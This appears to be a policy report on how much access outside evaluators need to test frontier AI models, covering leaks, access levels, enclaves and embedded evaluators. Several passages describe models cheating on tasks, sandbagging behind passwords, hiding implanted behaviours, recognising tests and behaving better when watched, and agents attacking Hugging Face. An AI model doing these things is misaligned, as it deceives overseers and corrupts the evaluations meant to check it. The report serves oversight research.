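These publicly known cases are probably not typical. Three came to light because the people responsible posted the model or opened it to everyone, and the fourth because someone talked to a journalist. A spy who copied a model would be unlikely to do any of these things. Hurel and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting such incidents and that disclosure remains limited. The record may therefore be missing leaks that nobody publicized, including ones that a developer discovered and handled privately.

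Few of the people involved resembled professional evaluators. LLaMA went to academics and other researchers, Miqu to a business customer and Sora to artists. The Mythos contractor comes closest because they reportedly did paid evaluation work, but the company behind that work has not been named. Nobody has publicly traced any of the four leaks to an evaluation organisation such as METR, Apollo Research or Irregular. Hurel and colleagues give examples for each threat, and none is a leak by such an organisation.

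This is only mild reassurance. Evaluation organisations handle far fewer models than the public does, and neither they nor the developers have to announce every lapse. Even if outsiders knew that none of UK AISI's first 30 model assessments had caused a leak, the risk could still be 5% per assessment, because at that rate 30 assessments would pass without a leak about 21% of the time (0.95^30).

Professional evaluators make security mistakes. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026), a configuration error involving Irregular left cyber tests of Claude models connected to the internet. This was a failure to contain the models during a test, but there is no indication that it gave anyone unauthorized access to them.

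## How deep must access go for a test to mean anything?

A developer could prevent many leaks by giving testers very little access, but a shallow test can easily miss a danger. How much access a tester needs depends on the claim they want to make. Chat access is enough to show that a model can write a working plan for an attack, if it writes one. If the model produces nothing dangerous, the tester still has to rule out that the prompt was badly chosen, that the model refused, that a rare behaviour didn't come up, or that the model hid its ability. Most arguments for deeper access are about how to interpret a test that found nothing.

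### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what a tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. They combine these into three levels, which they intend to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
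|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how well its safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
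| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective the tester chooses, the classifiers themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

A tester with AL1 access can ask dangerous questions, attack the safeguards and measure what the model does without them. Charnock and colleagues expect this to uncover mainly obvious weaknesses, and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 also lets the tester look for abilities that safety training has suppressed, which suits a model much more capable than its predecessor. Tests at this level can still miss a problem that never appears in the output, such as a model recognising a test without mentioning it. AL3 lets the tester look for such problems inside the model, though the tools are unreliable. Charnock and colleagues would use it when a model's abilities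 have increased sharply and the decision to release it depends on the result.

AL1, the lowest access level, includes a helpful-only model and four working weeks, which is more than its description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. A test that gives outsiders one week with a model therefore doesn't meet AL1.

More access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities reduce the number of runs a tester needs, which helps when time is short. But a tester who can only send prompts will struggle to find some backdoors even with the complete training data, and a tester with only a week can make little use of hundreds of pages of internal reports.

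Researchers also draw the boundaries between access levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning among the techniques that need white-box access or something close to it. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Testers who are promised "grey-box access" therefore can't be sure which methods they may use until the developer names them.

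### Prompting with and without safeguards

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what customers and ordinary attackers would encounter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access may be all a tester needs to test the safeguards themselves.

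To measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, a tester needs a helpful-only version with the filters off, but does not need access to the model's internals.

A tester with the right version of a model can still underestimate it if the token budget is too small. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking ability. When UK AISI let the model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the larger budget.

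A test also depends on staff having time to review the results. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, some of GPT-5.4's successes in METR's tests came from cheating. After reviewers found the cheating, METR lowered its estimate of the length of tasks the model could complete from about 13 hours to about 6. More access to the model's internals wouldn't have replaced that review.

### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research the raw reasoning of its models since GPT-5. Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why testers want this access. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a scenario indicating that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly almost every time, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples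 and in none of the comparison samples.

Access to the model's reasoning let Apollo report that the model often seemed aware it was being watched, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence. Without that access, Apollo could have reported only that the model behaved well. Seeing the reasoning adds a lot to testers' understanding without exposing any weights, but the reasoning is also valuable to anyone who wants to train a copy of the model.

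### Rare behaviour, rate limits and short windows

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging its task in each run, independent of other runs. The chance of seeing sabotage at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n, so a tester would need about 3,000 runs, or ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Developers often cap how much a tester can use the model. If each run is a long task and the cap allows 100 runs a day, whether the tester finds anything depends largely on how many days of access they have.

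| Working days | Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 95% |

If a model commits sabotage in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a scenario, a tester who has one week and can do 500 runs would probably see none. If the tester divides those runs evenly among ten scenarios and only one provokes the sabotage, the chance of seeing it is about 5%. Even 500 runs of the right scenario with no sabotage would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate above 6 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million similar tasks run by customers would lead to about 1,000 cases of sabotage.

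Raising the daily cap on runs helps as much as extending the testing window. A tester allowed 600 runs a day could finish 3,000 in a week without seeing any more of the model's internals. The main security risk is that more output makes the model easier to distil.

No practical cap on samples is high enough to test for very rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that n samples will almost always miss a behaviour much rarer than one in n, so a tester can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller. A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate such small chances for a particular answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to estimate them for prompts that nobody has tried, by measuring how likely many other prompts are to draw out the behaviour and extrapolating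 from the highest values. It is harder to calculate the chance that a model will sabotage a long task, because the model can do so in many ways and each step depends on what its tools return.

This assumes the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If it misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, 3,000 runs may reveal no more than 500 would.

### Fine-tuning to find the upper limit

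Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest numbers in favour of deeper access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget something, to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They then tried to recover that knowledge from the 64 resulting versions, and from one that other researchers had released, using five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

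The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The version with the best overall unlearning score got 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised that to only 28%, but the best attack that altered the model raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone when nearly all of it was still there.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also tried a private prompt attack developed by UK AISI, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. The exceptions show that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper limit, but it came close. It also needed little training, with no more than 128 examples and 16 steps.

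The advantage of tampering attacks over prompt attacks seems to depend on whether the model has unlearned knowledge to uncover. On the original model, which had not unlearned anything, the best prompt attack scored slightly higher than the best tampering attack (75% against 71%). Every version came from one small model, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

A developer that keeps the weights and sells no fine-tuning service could object that a fine-tuning test exaggerates the danger, because its customers can't fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues reply that engineers test buildings under greater loads than they expect, and that fine-tuning may also help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

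Fine-tuning can also counter sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two hid their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

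The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept such as deception in a model's activations. It judged only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger, a model that deliberately underperforms, and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, still worse than chance.

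Deep access still helped, because training on a single correct example of the test task was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. The blue team had trouble because honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters a great deal to a tester who wants to know whether a model is deceptive, but much less to one who wants to know the most it can do, since the score after training is the better estimate whether or not the model was sandbagging.

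Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The contest also involved only one blue team and few models, so its results can't establish how often these methods succeed.

### Do activations and gradients help?

Gradients let a tester calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that gradients can help reveal the trigger for a backdoor.

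Examining a model's activations may provide evidence that a problem is absent, which prompting rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. A tester who finds no pandering in sample conversations may have missed it. If a classifier reading the model's activations can't predict whether the user is liberal or conservative, the tester has a stronger reason to think that the answers won't depend on the user's politics. But their paper reviews earlier research and doesn't report a new experiment comparing auditors with different levels of access to the same models.

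*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that experiment, and its results are less favourable to white-box tools. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

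With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without needing activations. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat on the models with the strongest training against confession. One white-box tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

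The best-performing tools still required more than a chat window. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words the agent had chosen. A developer can allow all three without exposing weights or activations, and AuditBench suggests that this could help testers more than some kinds of white-box access would.

The agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it often failed to use evidence that its tools had found. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. The artificial models also raise doubts, because Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the way researchers implant a behaviour affects how well white-box tools detect it. They examined 19 versions of a small model with harmless quirks, using a technique that reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle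 layers. The technique worked better on versions that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). White-box tools may therefore look worse than they are when the training has damaged the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues worry about the opposite error, because this sort of training can leave obvious traces that would make the tools look better than they are.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

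In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, a policy post published with the auditing group AVERI in May 2026, Apollo Research argues that testers will need white-box tools, even imperfect ones, because models increasingly recognise tests. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every black-box evaluation and then behave differently for customers.

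Apollo had evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Testers need more than ordinary black-box access to edit a model's reasoning, but they don't need to see its internals. The argument for giving them access to activations is that models can recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

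Apollo Research wants outside testers to have, at a minimum, access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside testers should be able to do the same through an interface. More generally, they should get access equivalent to what the developer relied on for its own tests, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

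The main replies are that the tools are immature and expensive to use. The AuditBench results and the false alarms from probes in UK AISI's contest support the first reply. It is also unclear how many of Anthropic's 6.5% were false alarms. *AI Integrity* (2026) maintains that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but acknowledges that a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a great deal of computing. Using the tools also raises security concerns, since Hurel and colleagues rated access to internals as a high risk for theft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the depth of access a central difficulty and finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work.

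Apollo also sells evaluations, so it benefits from rules that give evaluators more access. Some of the literature in favour of deep access shares authors. Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2024 review, the fine-tuning experiments and the paper that defines AL1 to AL3, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the review. This overlap doesn't undermine the measurements, but it makes the papers' agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

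Apollo's most persuasive proposal is equal access, because it largely avoids the dispute over immature tools. Outsiders can't check a developer's safety argument based on activations without similar access. There is less reason to demand the tools if the developer found them useless.

For tests of dangerous knowledge, the evidence supports giving testers a helpful-only model, the ability to fine-tune it, and enough runs. These make up most of AL2's model access, and Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2. Access to activations matters most in tests for deception, which can't rely on what the model says.

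### What testers have received

The Future of Life Institute collected details of outside testing in 2025, partly from developers' answers to a survey. The table gives the deepest access and longest window each developer reported, so many testers probably got less. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, who give the window as less than a week in one place and one week in another.

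| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest window | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions through an API | A week or less | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting, no filters | 3 to 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
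| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | None |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. None of the five developers in the table reported giving testers fine-tuning, token probabilities or activations for the models listed there. The testers' access therefore matched AL1 at best, and those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had less time than AL1 requires. Google and xAI reported the longest testing windows but didn't name their testers, so outsiders can't ask those testers whether they had enough time.

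According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and details of how the safeguards work. But METR listed neither fine-tuning nor activations among what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that most outside evaluations still haven't included access to the live systems developers use internally.

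## How can testers see more without taking the model away?

Testers who need fine-tuning, activations or internal documents don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights. The developer can run the tester's instructions on its own servers, let the tester work at its offices, put the model and the test questions together in protected hardware, or explain how it ran its own experiments. An embedded evaluator stays with the developer for weeks or months and may use several of these methods.

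| Arrangement | What the tester sees | What the developer sees | What someone must trust | Main cost | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer API | Whatever the interface returns | Every prompt and reply, unless it promises not to look | The developer serves the right model and doesn't keep the questions | Building and guarding the interface | Fine-tuning, probes, large question sets |
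| On-site clean room | Potentially everything, including weights | The tester's work, often including the questions | The visitors won't leak what they see | Travel, supervision, staff time | Study of weights, logs and source code |
| Secure enclave | Agreed results | Only what both sides agree to release | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software | Preparation and code review | Secret question sets |
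| Review of the developer's experiments | Methods and reported results | The reviewer's criticisms | The developer reports its experiments honestly | Weeks of expert reading | Experiments too costly to repeat |
| Embedded evaluation | Selected models, records and staff | Much of the evaluator's work | The developer doesn't steer the evaluator away from problems | Months of skilled work | How a company trains, monitors and uses its models |

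### A richer interface

With structured access, the tester sends an instruction and the developer's servers carry it out. A tester looking for deception could ask the server to run 500 prompts, apply a probe to the activations in one layer of the model, and return a score for each prompt. The tester never receives the raw activations or the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

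The developer has to decide how much detail the interface returns. Honest testers want detailed answers and high query limits, but Tlaie and Farrell warn that an attacker could reconstruct sensitive parts of a model by querying such an interface systematically, especially if the answers are detailed and the number of queries is unlimited.

A more cautious developer can approve each question separately, though this also lets it refuse awkward ones. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, tried this in 2023 with the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote their code using mock data. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers learned that its recommendation system did not disproportionately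 promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, both sides avoided a long legal review.

An API does less to protect the tester. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of testing closed models are particularly weak at keeping evaluators' secrets. The tester has to trust the developer's promise not to store the questions, and cannot independently confirm which version of the model is answering.

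### Working in the developer's building

In a clean room, the developer supplies the computers, restricts their connections and checks whatever leaves. A clean team is the named people who may enter the room and who accept limits on working for competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two such rules that were under discussion for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. Company employees would watch the evaluators work, and nobody embedded at one developer could work at another at the same time. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, cover a secure on-site environment and "cool off periods".

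Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing because it gives the developer full control over access to weights and training data and makes it harder for testers to take anything away. But in 2025 they called it unfeasible for political reasons. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which backs nuclear inspectors, and governments may see foreign inspectors as spies or as a threat to their sovereignty.

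This is a good reason not to expect compulsory international inspections soon. But it hardly applies to an American company that invites an American nonprofit, and Tlaie and Farrell themselves recommended voluntary visits in the meantime.

On-site access doesn't help much if the visit is too short. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had six days there over three visits, according to Mother Jones. Because there was so much material to review, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

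### Five requirements for a remote test

If the tester works remotely, technology must replace some of the supervision. Tlaie and Farrell borrow five requirements for this from an earlier framework called structured transparency. For example, a government institute might want to ask an unreleased model 500 secret biology questions.

Input privacy means that the developer doesn't learn the questions and the institute doesn't get the weights. In theory, homomorphic encryption would let both sides encrypt everything and calculate with the encrypted numbers, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

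Output privacy means that nobody can work out the protected material from the results. The developer might release only an overall score or add a little statistical noise. This protects the model but can weaken the test. METR had to review individual runs to catch models cheating, which an overall score would not have revealed.

Input verification confirms that the institute is testing the right model. The developer can publish a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the model under test has a different hash, the developer has supplied another model, perhaps a safer one. Output verification shows that the published result is the one the test produced, for example through a log that nobody can edit without being detected.

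Flow governance means controlling who may start a test, approve code or receive results, and recording what they did. It mostly uses ordinary tools, such as separate permissions for each role and isolated networks.

Tlaie and Farrell thought secure enclaves were the most promising tool for input privacy, but they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

### How an enclave keeps two secrets

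An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.

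Encryption alone doesn't stop the software that handles the test questions from sending them to the developer. The chip therefore computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes, a step called attestation. Both sides compare the signed hashes with the hashes of the software they agreed to run, and release their secrets only if every hash matches. This check protects them only if someone they both trust has inspected that software and confirmed that it produces those hashes.

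OpenMined tested the procedure in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and UK AISI put biology questions on another. Each also supplied a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules for how the real model and questions could be used.
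3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. They could also check the attestation of the enclave, which ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud.
4. The two servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the results to the researcher, deleted what remained and shut down.

This procedure hides the questions from Anthropic and the weights from UK AISI. Anthropic could still read the test code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

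Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours to run. Trask and colleagues report that, with everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the remaining time, almost 27 minutes, reaching agreement. Neither total includes the time already spent setting up servers and changing firewall rules.

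The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. It showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it without giving each other their files. The pilot did not test whether the procedure could resist an attack, and neither organisation had to trust the procedure with a real secret.

Beers and Toner conclude that the foundational research problems have been solved and that larger models mainly require engineering. Their view isn't entirely an outside one, because they work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early support of its software in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Trask and colleagues were more cautious. A large model has to run on many processors at once, and they listed as a problem for further research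 that an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of communication between those processors.

The pilot also didn't fully verify its inputs. Attestation can show which code ran, but not that the developer supplied the same model that customers will use. Beers and Toner mention protection against model swapping as a possible future feature.

### A later trial with real secrets

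In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had confidential material to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI tested it with prompts that MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

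*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that this kind of test removes the need to choose between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), makes the more limited claim that each side can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. To meet this condition, Google would have had to rewrite much of the software that runs Gemini, which the team judged too difficult. Some of Google's code therefore ran without inspection or automatic checks, which AVERI knew and accepted.

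Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not independently reproduce every build of the operating system. An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against the user. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google. The arrangement still seems stronger than a promise not to store prompts, since Google would have had to defeat its own safeguards to read them. Using a cloud company with no stake in the result would provide better evidence.

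The Gemini trial partly answers Tlaie and Farrell's doubt about size. Companies have also begun to sell the underlying technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves. But the trial used a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors to hold the weights alone. Trask and colleagues list clusters of processors as the next step.

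Enclaves slow the processor by less than 5%, according to figures from Nvidia, so computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed set of secret questions that a tester will use repeatedly. A red-teamer who wants to change the test code after each surprising answer would face delays, because both sides have to approve new code.

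### Reviewing an experiment instead of repeating it

Some experiments are too expensive for outsiders to repeat, however much access the developer gives them. That is why outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss instead of repeating it.

Reviewers can assess such an experiment without the weights, but they need to know what data the staff used, how long they trained the model, what tools it had during the tests, and how they chose the models for comparison. A reviewer could see from the training records, for example, whether the staff stopped training while the scores were still rising, which would make the experiment underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

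A review requires few resources and exposes little, but the reviewer can criticise only what the developer discloses. A careful reviewer may notice a bad design but won't notice a run that staff left out of the report. The reviewer could reduce this risk by picking a few runs at random and asking for the raw logs.

After OpenAI released gpt-oss, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the fine-tuning and check the conclusion. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so a similar review of one would deserve less confidence.

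### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator can look for what a developer's report leaves out. In a 12 September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised to admit such evaluators. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day and spoke of "employee-like access", Boise State Public Radio reports.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models act as their developer intends. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over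 five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access too.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Time | Notable limit |
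|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could work covertly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards good results) | Not stated | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
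| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the internals of models during training | Not stated | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These arrangements allow tests that an API can't support. Apollo will assess a claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developer. This assessment requires training data and records of how staff responded to problems. Apollo will also assess whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run and read the records of the systems that monitor the run.

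Evidence from inside a company also helps with an old weakness of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is hard to learn from a test what a model will do elsewhere (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company have less of this problem, because the model wasn't being tested when it produced them.

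OpenAI's terms still give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Evaluators can't read employees' Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic lists this kind of check as one purpose of embedding. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reports.

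### What embedding does to independence

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under the letter's conditions, a developer should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. That doesn't show its findings will be biased, but Accenture could lose more than this one contract if it writes a harsh report.

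METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic said in September that it was discussing embedded work that METR would pay for. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with few qualified people, but the source of funding is easier to change. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

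Company control over conversations seems a more immediate problem. An observer in the room can stop an evaluator from copying a trade secret, but employees may be less willing to admit mistakes in front of that observer. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October added to this worry. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and it disputed one former employee's statement that staff were afraid to speak to evaluators. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

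None of this makes an embedded evaluator less independent than a tester with an API key, who also depends on the developer's permission and sees much less. But embedding adds the risk that the public will mistake a report from inside the company for a verdict on the whole company. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets METR set its own priorities, but only within the largest training run. That run is a sensible place to start, but if the worst misbehaviour happened in another, METR's report could be accurate and still miss it.

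## What must an evaluation organisation do to protect a model?

Evaluators who work in a developer's building use the developer's computers and follow its security rules. An organisation that tests a model from its own office has to provide much of that security itself, and has to convince the developer beforehand that it can. Hurel and colleagues provide a table of controls that each side can apply when a developer gives a tester access under a contract or memorandum of understanding.

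Technical controls are features of a computer system, such as a password that expires. Procedural controls are things people do, such as reading logs, and contractual controls are promises. The original table sorts them by risk. Sorted by the stage of a test, the main ones are:

| Stage | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the test; an API limited to the agreed task | Vetting and staff screening; need-to-know approval; security training | Assessment of the tester's security; protection of intellectual property; safe harbour for research in good faith |
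| During the test | Multifactor login; hardware keys; isolated fine-tuning; environments that block exports | Session logs; monitoring for unusual activity; rules for storing transcripts | Notice of breaches; prompt disclosure of dangerous capabilities; a ban on collecting data for distillation |
| After the test | Automatic expiry of logins | Termination checklists; checks on remaining access | Destruction of data; a search for dormant accounts |

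Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for all the technical controls, need-to-know approval, and reviewing patterns in a tester's queries. They mark everything else as joint and assign no task to the tester alone. The "joint" label leaves it unclear who should do each task, even when only one side can do it, such as the tester training its own staff or the developer closing accounts on its own servers. A contract that only repeats the word could leave each side assuming that the other has done the work.

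### Before access

An evaluation organisation might have four weeks to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. It wants a helpful-only version of the model and permission to fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The two sides agree on the scope first, because the other controls depend on it. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers request only the access their test needs, and that developers make it technically difficult to extract more. This organisation doesn't need to read the weights, so it can do without a secure enclave.

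An evaluation organisation needs strong security. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to give sufficient security guarantees, particularly when they receive a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. A thief who stole a login to a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, would have a more dangerous tool than one who stole a customer account, although both use the same kind of interface.

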